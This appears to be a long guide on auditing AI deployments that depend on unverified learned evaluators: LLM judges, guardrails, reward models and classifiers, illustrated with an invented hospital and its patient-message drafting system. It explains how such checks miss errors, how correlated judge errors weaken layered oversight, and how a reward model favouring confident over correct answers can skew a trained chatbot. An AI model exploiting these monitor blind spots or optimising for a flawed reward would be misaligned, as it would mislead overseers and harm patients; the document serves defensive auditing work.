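# Auditing AI deployments for reliance on unverified learned evaluators

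## What learned evaluators do in a deployment and how reliance on them goes wrong

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose score, label, ranking or verdict a person or another part of a system acts on. Spam filters are a familiar example. A guardrail is a classifier that blocks or flags inputs or outputs it labels unsafe. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare outputs. A reward model is trained to score outputs so that developers can use the scores to train or select another model.

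In practice, finding out how often a learned evaluator is right requires comparing its verdicts with answers from an independent source. A programmer can read a rule that rejects every message over 2,000 characters and predict what it will do with any message, but a learned evaluator's verdicts depend on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, so reading its code does not show how accurate it is. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that the adoption of LLM judges has outpaced this kind of scrutiny. An auditor looking for unverified evaluators identifies the verdicts on which something in the deployment depends and asks what evidence there is for trusting each one.

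### Four uses

A gate is an evaluator whose verdict decides, without a person, whether something proceeds. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) allows airport security to use software instead of a screener to check images of cabin bags from explosive detection equipment for prohibited items. A screener has to resolve any alarm the software raises, but if neither the software nor the explosive detector raises one, the bag can go through without anyone looking at its image, and so can a knife that the software missed.

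A ranker puts items in order, which decides what gets attention first. A router sends each item down one path or another, and is easy to overlook because it doesn't block anything. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a router used at a large Dutch academic hospital in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted incoming patient messages into four categories: general, results, medications and paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, with instructions and selected details from the patient's chart, which a second model, GPT-4, used to draft a reply. A message about a drug reaction that was misclassified as paperwork would have reached GPT-4 with the wrong instructions. Epic, the company behind the hospital's record system, had chosen the categories, so the hospital relied on a sorting scheme it had not designed.

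An evaluator can also supply the measurements for a quality report. At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, safety teams follow a daily figure for the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a random sample of what users saw that day, weighted towards popular and risky items. An LLM labels each item against the written policy, and a statistical correction for the weighting turns the labels into an estimate for the whole platform. The labels aren't used to take down posts, but people do act on them. A weekly shift beyond a set size alerts the person on call, and a biased labeller could mask a real rise or produce a false one.

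The remaining use is as a training signal. For example, a bank might want its customer chatbot to explain overdraft fees better. It could have a reward model score several candidate answers to each question, then train the chatbot towards the high-scoring ones. If the reward model scores confident answers above correct ones, training will push the chatbot towards confidence, and this flaw will remain after the bank stops using the reward model.

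One model may serve in more than one of these places. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a paper on search systems, Dietz distinguishes the judge that scores rival systems for a leaderboard from the judge inside a system that reorders results or filters training data. When a system contains the leaderboard judge, or one much like it, the system's score partly reflects its access to that judge's signal. The bank would have the same problem if it trained its chatbot on a reward model's scores and then used the same reward model to report the chatbot's quality.

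### How people measure an evaluator

Ground truth is the answer people use to check an evaluator. It comes from qualified people, such as a policy expert who labels a post, or from observed outcomes, such as the result of searching a bag by hand. It is seldom perfect. Dobi and colleagues report tests in which even the majority vote of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer's decision.

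Two rates summarize the comparison. Sensitivity here is the share of acceptable items that the evaluator passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable items that it rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an evaluator that passes everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Published studies often reverse the meanings of "sensitivity" and "specificity" because they treat the fault as the thing to detect. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, tested LLM guardrails on drafted replies to patients at Stanford Health Care and used "sensitivity" for the share of errors that a guardrail finds. Dobi and colleagues use it for the share of violations that the labeller catches. Both are much closer to specificity as defined above. A reviewer who copies a supplier's "sensitivity" into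 a table without checking its definition may record how rarely the evaluator raises false alarms in a column meant to show how often it stops something harmful, or the reverse.

The input distribution is the mix of cases that a deployed system receives, with their frequencies. An evaluator may do well on one kind of case and badly on another, so its overall error rates change when the mix changes. The mix matters even when the error rates stay the same. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one view in a thousand goes to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, roughly half of its flags will be false. On a platform full of violations, a much smaller share of the same labeller's flags would be false.

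Evidence about an evaluator also has a validity scope, meaning the inputs, task, version and manner of use for which it holds. Aviation authorities specify this scope in some detail. The European Civil Aviation Conference's public list of baggage detectors, updated in July (ECAC, 2026), ties a product from the developer SeeTrue to named scanner hardware, version 41.11.0 of the detection algorithm, three trays identified by part number, and a dated document on how to operate the checkpoint. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports another approval, which covers one scanner model and "alarm-only" screening, where staff look only at the images that set off an alarm. An airport that used the same software on a different scanner would be outside the scope of that approval, even if the software performed well.

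### Three faults in the evidence

An evaluator is unverified when no ground-truth evidence covers the version, task and inputs in use. This can happen in three ways, which require different fixes.

Sometimes no evidence exists, or none that the buyer can see. CASRA, a Swiss research centre, surveyed baggage detectors from ten companies for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). Some of the companies disclosed nothing about detection or false alarm rates. The others claimed detection rates above 80% for almost all kinds of item, and often above 90%, but they had no common set of test items, so CASRA treated the figures as a rough estimate that could not support a comparison between products. The survey dates from an early phase of certification and is no guide to that market today, but buyers are commonly in this position. A supplier may well have run a test and kept the result to itself.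 Until the airport sees that result, it knows no more than if there had been no test, so it has to obtain the evidence or produce its own.

In other cases the evidence is there but concerns another version of the evaluator, or another task. CASRA noted that suppliers had tested some detectors only on certain scanner models, although they could tune them to others. With LLM judges a new version can come from a change that looks trivial. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge as a combination of six things:

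- the model's saved weights;
- the template that wraps the text;
- the rubric;
- the settings by which the model picks its words;
- the parser that extracts a verdict from the reply;
- the software that serves the model.

On this definition, changing any of them produces a different judge. The paper's own figures suggest that the difference matters in practice. On 102 benchmark tasks, one model with unchanged weights picked the better of two answers 82% of the time under neutral instructions and 59% of the time under strict ones, with ties counted as misses. Someone who tested the neutral wording but deployed the strict one would have no test results for the deployed judge.

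Test results can also stop being a reliable guide when an evaluator's task changes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the better of two guardrails flagged communication problems in 32 of 100 drafts, while the physician flagged them in 16. The guardrail flagged clinical reasoning problems in 36 drafts, and the physician flagged them in 54. Good results for a judge on the wording of replies would therefore be weak grounds for letting it decide whether their medical content is safe. After either kind of change, someone has to repeat the test on the version in use and for the decision it makes.

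The hardest fault to notice is sound evidence that does not cover the inputs the evaluator receives. The test report may have correct numbers and match the deployed version and task, but its test cases may come from a different population. Dietz points out that trust in a judge rests on its agreement with people on a validation set and on the assumption that this agreement carries over to real cases. She regards scores outside the validation context as extrapolations.

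An average can hide poor performance on some cases even when the test included them. Usami and colleagues ran one judge on 485 further tasks, and overall it cleared both of their working thresholds. Under strict instructions, however, it chose the better answer on only 58 of the 154 tasks that depended on following precise requirements. They present this figure only as a description of their sample, but a company whose inputs were mostly such tasks would have more reason to expect that rate than the average. The remedy is to divide the inputs into strata, which are defined groups such as messages in Spanish, and to count and test each one separately.

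### An invented hospital

An example with an invented hospital and invented numbers illustrates all of these terms. The hospital's patients send 10,000 messages a week, and an LLM drafts a reply to each. An LLM judge then checks each draft and acts as a gate. If the judge passes the draft, the system sends it to the patient unread; otherwise, the draft goes to a clinician. The hospital's limit on harm is that at most 5% of the drafts sent unread may be unacceptable.

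Real hospitals have reason to be more careful than this. According to TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?*, best practice is for a health professional to review every AI-generated message before it goes to a patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a test of six LLMs on real, anonymised patient messages. The drafts contained enough errors and premature diagnoses that some participating physicians did not want to use the tool.

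Adding a judge helps only to the extent that it catches drafts with errors. In the closest real parallel, a validation by Chen and colleagues, the physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts, and the better guardrail found errors in 36. The researchers chose the 100 to balance flagged and unflagged drafts, so 57% doesn't estimate how often ordinary drafts contain errors. The gap between the physician's count and the guardrail's matters for a hospital that plans to send drafts unread once the guardrail passes them.

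The invented hospital's messages fall into four groups, and each message counts in one group only:

| Group | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| English, about an adult | 70% |
| English, about a child | 12% |
| Spanish | 13% |
| With a photo | 5% |

The supplier has provided one test of the judge. Clinicians labelled 500 English drafts as acceptable or unacceptable, 480 about adults and 20 about children, and the supplier compared the judge's verdicts with their labels.

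| Clinicians' label | Judge passed | Judge referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Unacceptable | 15 | 35 | 50 |

In this test, the judge passed 405 of 450 good drafts (a sensitivity of 0.90) and stopped 35 of 50 bad ones (a specificity of 0.70). This is real evidence, with ground truth from qualified people, and many buyers have less. But the hospital's limit applies to the share of bad drafts among those sent unread, which also depends on how often the LLM writes bad drafts. The test included no Spanish drafts.

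To decide whether the hospital may rely on the judge, a reviewer follows a series of steps, each using the results of earlier ones. The reviewer first lists every learned evaluator in the deployment, including those inside purchased products, and ranks them by how much depends on each. Next, the reviewer examines the evidence for the evaluator, noting who tested it, against what ground truth, in which version and for which task. The reviewer uses these details to write down the conditions under which the evidence holds, then compares those conditions with the messages the hospital receives. Where the evidence falls short, clinicians label a sample of local cases and the reviewer tests the judge on them. The findings then go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital uses the purchase contract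 to require anything only the supplier can provide, such as test records or warning of a new version.

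## Listing the learned evaluators and ranking how much depends on each

The managers of the invented hospital can readily name one learned evaluator, the judge that decides which drafts go to patients without human review. They bought it as a safety measure and discussed it at length. The deployment contains five more that nobody thought of as evaluators. If a reviewer asks the managers for a list, they will name only one of the six, so the review has to begin with a search of the deployment.

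### Searching the deployment

The simplest way to begin is to follow one real message from the patient to the reply and note every point where software scores, sorts or filters something. At each point, the reviewer asks whether any person or program would have acted differently if the score had been different. If not, nothing depends on the score and it can stay off the list. At the hospital, this turns up the gate judge, which everyone knew about, and also an urgency classifier, which alerts a nurse to messages it marks as urgent.

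However, each message takes only one route. A message without a photo would bypass any model that screens only photos, so the reviewer should trace at least one message from each of the hospital's four groups. Tracing also misses programs that run in overnight batches, and anything inside a service if the hospital can see only the requests it sends and the answers it gets back.

Configuration files and prompts fill some of these gaps. The files show which models the system can call and which scores send an item down which path, including paths that no traced message took. Prompts are worth reading in full, because one instruction can turn a model listed as a writer into an evaluator as well. For example, a drafting prompt might end by telling the model to rate its confidence and withhold any draft below seven out of ten. In the hospital's search settings, the reviewer finds a reranker, a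 model that orders passages from the hospital's medical guidance by relevance. The top five go into the drafting prompt. The trace had shown only that a search returned five passages. The files won't include settings that a supplier keeps in its web console, or checks that it builds into a hosted service.

Invoices and logs of API calls (requests that one program sends to another) record which models ran, even when the configuration suggests otherwise. The reviewer matches each model in them to an entry on the list and investigates any without a match. At the hospital, a burst of calls every Sunday night matches nothing in the live system. The calls come from a script in the quality department that has an LLM judge score 200 of that week's unread replies for a report to the safety committee. This comparison will miss models that run on the hospital's own machines, because they make no outside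 calls, and models whose price is included in a licence. It will also miss checks that a supplier runs while answering a call to another model, because the log shows only one request and the invoice only one charge.

The hospital's guardrail is hidden in that way, and the reviewer learns of it only by talking to the people who run the system. An administrator mentions that some drafts take twice as long as others. She explains that the drafting service has a safety filter, which she switched on in the supplier's console. When the filter flags a draft, the LLM writes a new one before the hospital receives anything.

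Interviews also show how people use a score. A product may present its label as advice, but if busy clinicians open only the messages with a red flag, the label determines what they read. But operators may forget evaluators that never cause them trouble, and they seldom know how a supplier trained its models.

The last step is therefore to ask the suppliers which models scored the training data and the published results. This can reveal many dependencies. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) used technical reports and papers to trace by hand what went into 15 families of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They sorted the dependencies into 13 types. Several of these are learned evaluators, which filter training data by quality, label it, remove unsafe material from it, rank answers for preference training, screen a finished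 model's outputs, or grade its benchmark answers. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets and other items, some of them nine steps away from the finished model.

A supplier can answer the question honestly and still be wrong. The developers of the open model OLMo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. But Hong and colleagues found that a Llama model had rewritten some of the prompts in OLMo 3's training data. Those prompts had been rewritten in one dataset and copied into a second, from which OLMo 3's training data drew them. A model that had scored or filtered the data could be missed in the same way.

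Public documents are a poor substitute for asking developers directly. In 14 of the 15 families, developers did not name the sources of some dependencies, and the maps for closed models were generally smaller because their developers disclosed less. Only four maps included an output guardrail or another model called at runtime, though this may reflect what developers choose to report more than how many use guardrails. The counts are also probably too low because they rely on one document per item.

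Since every answer can lead to another question, the reviewer needs a rule for when to stop. Hong and colleagues stopped when they reached a website, an API, another foundation model or an item they could not identify. It seems reasonable for a hospital to go back as far as the models that scored a listed item's training data or test results, and to write "unknown" where the supplier has no answer. Here the supplier replies that it trained the drafting LLM with a reward model, which brings the list to six.

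### What a bill of materials can add

Some of this searching may already have been done, if the supplier has an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries and the European Commission, published a set of minimum elements for such lists. The elements are voluntary. They fall into seven groups, covering the bill itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance indicators. Several are useful for finding evaluators, including some whose names don't suggest it:

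| Element | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| System components | Which models the system contains, including classifiers |
| System data flow | How data moves between components, and which outside services receive it |
| Model version, timestamp and hash | Whether the model in use is the one that someone tested |
| Model description | Intended use, known limitations and lineage, meaning the earlier models from which this one derives |
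| Model training properties | Whether the developer used reinforcement learning, which often involves a reward model |
| Dataset provenance and dependencies | Which steps and tools labelled or filtered the data, some of which may be models |
| Security controls | Input and output filters, which may be guardrails |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Unlike a version name, it can show that two copies of a model are identical.

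The list has no element for evidence that a model does its task accurately, or for the conditions under which someone obtained that evidence. The group for performance indicators seems the natural place for it, but its only two elements are for security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation, and operational performance, whose examples include uptime, response time and the number of requests handled. A supplier could fill in every element for the hospital's gate judge without mentioning that the judge passed 15 of 50 unacceptable drafts.

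This omission is reasonable in a document about cybersecurity, and a supplier has other places to put the information. The elements allow for a description of evaluation datasets, a note of known limitations and a link to a model card, the summary that developers often publish with a model. A model card may well contain accuracy figures, but Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM* that developers write their own model cards, so the figures still need checking.

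The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may handle the matter differently. Without it, a bill can look the same whether a judge's verdict triggers a message to a patient or only appears beside the draft on a clinician's screen. Later versions could close both gaps, since the document is likely to change as AI develops, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement of the elements by the French agency ANSSI.

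A supplier might instead offer an ordinary software bill that meets the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners. These elements apply to all software, including AI, but don't cover anything specific to AI. Such a bill could identify the hospital's judge and its version without describing the judge's training data or known limitations.

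*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how complete these bills are for models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. From a snapshot of 2,942,466 models, the researchers kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran an open-source generator that arranges the contents of the model's public page and files as a bill of materials, then counted which fields were filled. On the generator's own completeness scale, the average bill scored 54 out of 100 and the best scored 69.

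| Field | Share of the 97,940 bills |
|---|---|
| Model version | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Metric | 0% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Type of autonomy | 0% |

Counting filled fields would overstate how many bills had informative descriptions. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 had one that contained any information.

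The zeros need more caution, because many developers publish test results with their models and it would be odd if none of nearly 98,000 had done so. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear, and this seems a likelier explanation for the zeros than a failure by every developer to report results. A reviewer who reads "metric: none" in a generated bill should therefore open the model's page before concluding that nobody measured anything. The figure for technical limitations is a more believable indication of what developers write, because it varies with how well they document everything else. Limitations appeared in 49% of bills for models that had both a research paper and a named dataset, and in 7% of bills for models with neither.

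A generator with access to the developer's own records can do better, at least for some fields. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) tested one on eight open-source projects after adding software to log each training run. They rated 59% of the 124 resulting fields as error-free and another 32% as good with minor omissions. Metrics copied from the logs were consistently correct. Limitations were harder to fill in because the files often lacked the necessary information. The trial was small, but it suggests that a buyer should ask the supplier to generate the bill from its internal records and expect to ask about limitations separately. Even a correctly copied metric doesn't show which cases the developer tested or who decided what the right answers were.

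The hospital's reranker is an open model downloaded from a public site, so the reviewer can generate a bill of materials for it in minutes. For the rest, the supplier has to provide one. Either way, the bill gives the reviewer leads to follow, but it may omit evaluators that the system uses.

### A record for each evaluator

Each evaluator that the search turns up gets a record. It should be short enough for someone to keep up to date, and needs to cover:

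- what the evaluator scores, and how many cases it scores in a week;
- what happens after each possible verdict, and who or what acts on it;
- who supplies it, in which version, and on what underlying model;
- how the reviewer found it;
- what evidence exists about its accuracy.

The last entry stays empty for now because tracing the evidence is a separate task. Where the reviewer cannot establish something, the record should read "unknown", since a blank could mean that nobody looked. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also recommends writing "unknown" for a missing version number.

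A record describes one use of a model. The hospital's gate judge and its reporting judge run on the same LLM, but they have different prompts, receive different material and affect different decisions. They get a record each, with a note that the underlying model is the same. The hospital's six records, in brief, look like this:

| Evaluator | What it scores each week | What its verdict changes | Supplier and version | How the reviewer found it |
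|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency classifier | 10,000 messages | Whether a nurse gets an alert | Patient-portal company; version unknown | Following a message |
| Search reranker | Guidance passages for 10,000 drafts | Which five passages the drafting LLM receives | Open model run by the hospital; hash recorded | Search settings |
| Guardrail | 10,000 drafts | Whether the LLM writes a new draft | Drafting supplier; version unknown | Interview |
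| Gate judge | 10,000 drafts | Whether a reply goes out unread | Drafting supplier; version shown in the logs | Following a message |
| Reporting judge | 200 unread replies | The error rate reported to the safety committee | Quality department, using the gate judge's LLM with another prompt | API logs |
| Reward model | None now; it scored drafts during training | How the drafting LLM writes | Drafting supplier; version unknown | Question to the supplier |

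Half of the versions are unknown. A supplier could therefore replace the urgency classifier or the guardrail without the hospital knowing, unless the purchase contract requires notice.

### Ranking them by what an error would do

Testing an evaluator properly takes clinicians' time, so the hospital has to decide which evaluators to test first. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for years, because they use many statistical models to set prices, grant loans and estimate losses. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) sets out how banks should handle it. The Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued the guidance in April 2026 to replace a 2011 version.

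According to the guidance, an effective inventory holds enough information for a bank to understand the risks of its models, individually and together. The bank then judges each model's materiality, or how much depends on it, by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how far the model's output affects business decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is what the model is used for, and uses such as meeting regulatory requirements carry more weight. Models of high materiality get more rigorous oversight. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to keep it on the list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more.

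A hospital can use most of this approach. Exposure corresponds to the share of cases that an evaluator affects, and purpose corresponds to the consequence of an error. Because evaluators so often serve as checks on something else, the ranking should also reflect whether anyone would notice an error and whether a later check would catch it. An error that a clinician corrects within the hour does less harm than the same error repeated for a year.

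| Rank | Evaluator | What an error could do | Share of cases affected | Would staff notice? | Would a later check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate judge | Send a patient harmful advice | All drafts | Seldom | No |
| 2 | Urgency classifier | Delay urgent care | All messages | Often too late | In part, if the reply tells the patient to get help |
| 3 | Reporting judge | Hide a failing gate | 200 replies, standing in for all that go out unread | No | No |
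| 4 | Reward model | Skew the way every draft is written | All drafts | Hard to see in any one draft | In part, by the gate judge |
| 5 | Guardrail | Leave a dangerous draft in place | All drafts | Seldom | In part, by the gate judge |
| 6 | Search reranker | Give the LLM the wrong guidance | All drafts | Yes, in drafts that clinicians read | In part, by the gate judge |

The share of cases does little to separate the six, because five of them affect every message. The gate judge ranks first because the replies it passes go to patients with no further check. If it passes local drafts at the rate at which it passed the supplier's, 420 in 500, about 8,400 replies a week will go out without anyone reading them first. The urgency classifier ranks lower, even though a missed emergency could do more harm than most bad replies. When the classifier misses a message about chest pain, the patient still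 gets a reply, and a good one will say to call an ambulance. The gate judge determines whether a bad one goes out instead, so the classifier's errors are more dangerous if the judge is poor.

The reporting judge ranks third because the safety committee has no other regular measure of how well the gate works. If the judge is too lenient, the committee will see a low error rate and change nothing. A ranking by direct harm would put the judge last, since no patient sees its output.

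The reward model ranks below it because its flaws show up in the drafts, which clinicians can examine directly without access to the reward model. The reranker is at the bottom for now. If the hospital began showing patients the top passage as an answer, a bad ranking would reach them with no judge in between, and the reviewer would have to move the reranker up.

Some organisations produce rankings like this by scoring each column from one to five and multiplying the scores. This can place a frequent nuisance above a rare death, and the result looks more exact than the judgments behind it. Six evaluators are few enough to compare in words. Someone with sixty might use a formula for a first sort and then review the top of the list by hand.

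The guidance also tells banks to assess risk in aggregate, because models may depend on one another or share data, assumptions and methods, so one fault can affect several at once. An inventory that records each model separately can miss this. The hospital's two judges, which share an LLM, are an example. For vendor products, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never see the code, data or method, but holds that the same principles apply. The bank should have the product validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, and keep comparing its output with real outcomes.

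The guidance is a limited precedent. It isn't binding, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they consider both new and fast-changing. Applied to the hospital by analogy, the guidance would cover an ordinary urgency classifier but not the LLM judges ranked first and third. For tools outside its scope, banks have to work out suitable controls from their general risk management.

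*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published on the same day by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request would gather views but would not itself set rules.

### When a second check adds little

The last column of the ranking is the easiest to get wrong because a later check may protect less than it seems to. Four of the hospital's evaluators have such a check, and how much it protects depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the evaluator.

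Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad drafts, and a bad draft gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, which is 1%. If the misses are correlated, the share is larger. For two checks with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their misses, the share of bad drafts that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two checks each have a miss rate of 0.10 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a bad draft is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bad drafts, the first check misses 100. The second catches 45 of those, compared with 90 if it were independent. Its accuracy when tested alone is the same in both cases, so testing each check separately would not reveal the difference.

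Correlations of roughly this size occur among LLM judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges shared a tendency to overuse the label "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong labels on those 51 items but was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole set.

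A standard formula turns the average correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For *n* judges with average correlation *r*, it is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 give about 2.2 effective votes, hence the paper's title. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which gives about 3.5 effective votes. Both panels had far fewer effective votes than judges, but the difference between the two results is a reason not to apply either figure to a new task.

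Choosing better judges may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped more among the highly accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system was significantly better when the analysis ignored shared errors but not when it allowed for them.

Models' errors can overlap simply because some questions are hard for all of them. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to separate this effect from closer resemblance between models. They gave 18 LLMs from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology. For each pair of models, they estimated how often both should fail a question, given how many of the other 16 failed it, and compared this with how often both did. They gave more weight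 to easy questions, where a joint failure is harder to attribute to chance. They also measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer, adjusting for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. On both measures, some pairs, including pairs from different companies, were significantly more alike than independent models should be.

The researchers then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 other questions, in law and business. The more a judge's failures resembled those of the model it was judging, the more likely it was to approve that model's wrong answers, relative to its usual record. The rank correlation was 0.51 for joint failures and 0.52 for identical wrong answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. When they repeated this on mathematics problems with the 14 models still available, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

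The hospital's judge may therefore be weakest on the mistakes that the drafting LLM tends to make. The evidence for this is limited, because the study used only three models as judges and only English questions, and it does not establish why the models resemble one another. The questions also came from exams, which differ from replies to patients.

The remedy for the overlap is less clear. Kuai and colleagues combined the three judges' votes, giving less weight to judges that resembled each other or the model under test. Accuracy rose from 84.7% under simple majority voting to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing which judges were accurate. With only three judges, there was perhaps little room for adjusting for similarity to help. The range of correlations in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests a simpler measure,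 choosing a second judge that is unlike the first. The most similar pair had a correlation of 0.60 and the least similar 0.16. If those figures held for two checks that each miss 10% of bad drafts, the first pair would let 6.4% of bad drafts through and the second pair 2.4%.

At the hospital, the problem is most serious for the two judges that share an LLM. In the supplier's test, the gate judge missed 30% of unacceptable drafts. If the reporting judge also misses 30%, and the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 19.5% of all unacceptable drafts. That is 65% of the drafts the gate let through, which are the replies the reporting judge is meant to catch. For every 100 bad replies sent to patients, the weekly sample would indicate about 35, and the safety committee could not know about the rest. If the judges' errors were independent, the sample would indicate 70.

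Under these assumptions, a second gate judge would still cut the share of bad drafts that get through from 30% to 19.5%, though a manager who assumed the judges' errors were independent would expect 9%. It would also send more good drafts to clinicians, because a draft would have to pass both judges.

The reviewer cannot tell from the inventory how correlated the two checks' errors are. A shared underlying model is a good reason to suspect a high correlation, but having different suppliers doesn't establish a low one. Someone has to run both checks on the same drafts, have clinicians label those drafts without seeing either verdict, and count how often both checks pass a bad draft. Until the hospital has that count, the reviewer should rank each evaluator as if the check behind it were not there.

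## Tracing the evidence behind each evaluator

The evidence entry is still empty in all six of the hospital's records. Suppliers usually have something to put there, often a single percentage. The reviewer has to trace that percentage to the test that produced it, because a good evaluator and a useless one can get the same percentage.

### From a percentage to a test

The company that runs the invented hospital's patient portal advertises its urgency classifier as "95% accurate". When the reviewer asks about the test, the company sends its counts:

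| Label | Classifier alerted a nurse | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 40 | 1,860 | 1,900 |

The classifier was right about 1,900 of 2,000 messages, or 95%, but it missed 60 of the 100 urgent ones. A classifier that never alerted anyone would also have been right about 1,900, so the company could have advertised it with the same figure. A percentage therefore means little until the reviewer knows what it measures.

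The reviewer also needs to know where the counts came from. The company tested version 3.1 on messages from other clinics, and it cannot say which version the hospital runs. A larger LLM supplied the labels and no nurse checked them, so the 60 messages counted as missed are messages that the two models labelled differently. The company's own staff ran the test. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company also chose which figure to advertise, and it had a commercial reason to leave out the 60% miss rate for urgent messages.

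For an LLM judge, the reviewer needs the full prompt as well as the version number, because rewording the prompt can by itself change the results. This happened in the tests by Usami and colleagues described earlier.

Published research needs the same care. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM judges react to small edits. According to their abstract, asking a model to be accurate pushes two kinds of overclaiming in opposite directions, but in the body of the paper they list those effects as "not measured here". The abstract also gives a range of results for five public datasets, but the results table has the relevant figures for only four. The paper reports its main measurements in full, and they are useful, but a reviewer who copied from the abstract would have recorded a result that the study had not measured.

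### A scale of evidence

It helps to grade what the tracing turns up, so that a brochure and a clinical test don't look alike in the records.

| Level | Evidence | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that the buyer can see | Nothing about accuracy |
| 1 | A supplier's summary, without sound labels or enough detail to check it | That the supplier says it ran a test |
| 2 | A score on a public benchmark | How the evaluator compares with others on those items |
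| 3 | A documented test of the same task on cases from elsewhere, with ground truth from qualified people or outcomes | Its error rates on cases like those |
| 4 | An independent test on local cases, with the same kind of ground truth | Its error rates on the buyer's own cases |

The levels grade the evidence, not the evaluator. A local test in which a judge misses half of all bad drafts is level 4 evidence against using that judge. A higher level does not make up for a tiny sample, so a supplier's careful test of 5,000 cases may deserve more weight than a local test of 30.

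The hospital's records now read as follows:

| Evaluator | Level | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| Gate judge | 3 | Supplier's test on 500 English drafts that clinicians labelled; the version matches the hospital's logs, but the supplier has not confirmed the prompt |
| Urgency classifier | 1 | "95% accurate", with labels from an LLM |
| Reporting judge | 0 | Nobody has compared it with people |
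| Reward model | 0 | The supplier keeps its results private |
| Guardrail | 2 | A score on a public set of unsafe chat messages |
| Search reranker | 2 | A score on a public search benchmark |

The urgency classifier would reach level 3 if nurses had labelled the 2,000 messages. The company's counts are detailed, but they are based on another model's labels.

Level 2 is easy to overrate because a public benchmark has a name and other people use it. Chen and colleagues tested how many of the labels in such datasets a program could reproduce without understanding the answers. They trained simple predictors on surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. Given two answers to the same question, the predictors picked the one the label favoured in 55% to 67% of pairs, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

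In the RewardBench dataset, the designers had tried to stop the preferred answer from being the longer one. This left the opposite clue, so always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, whose labels are people's votes. The researchers could not tell whether length and layout partly swayed the voters or whether better answers simply look different.

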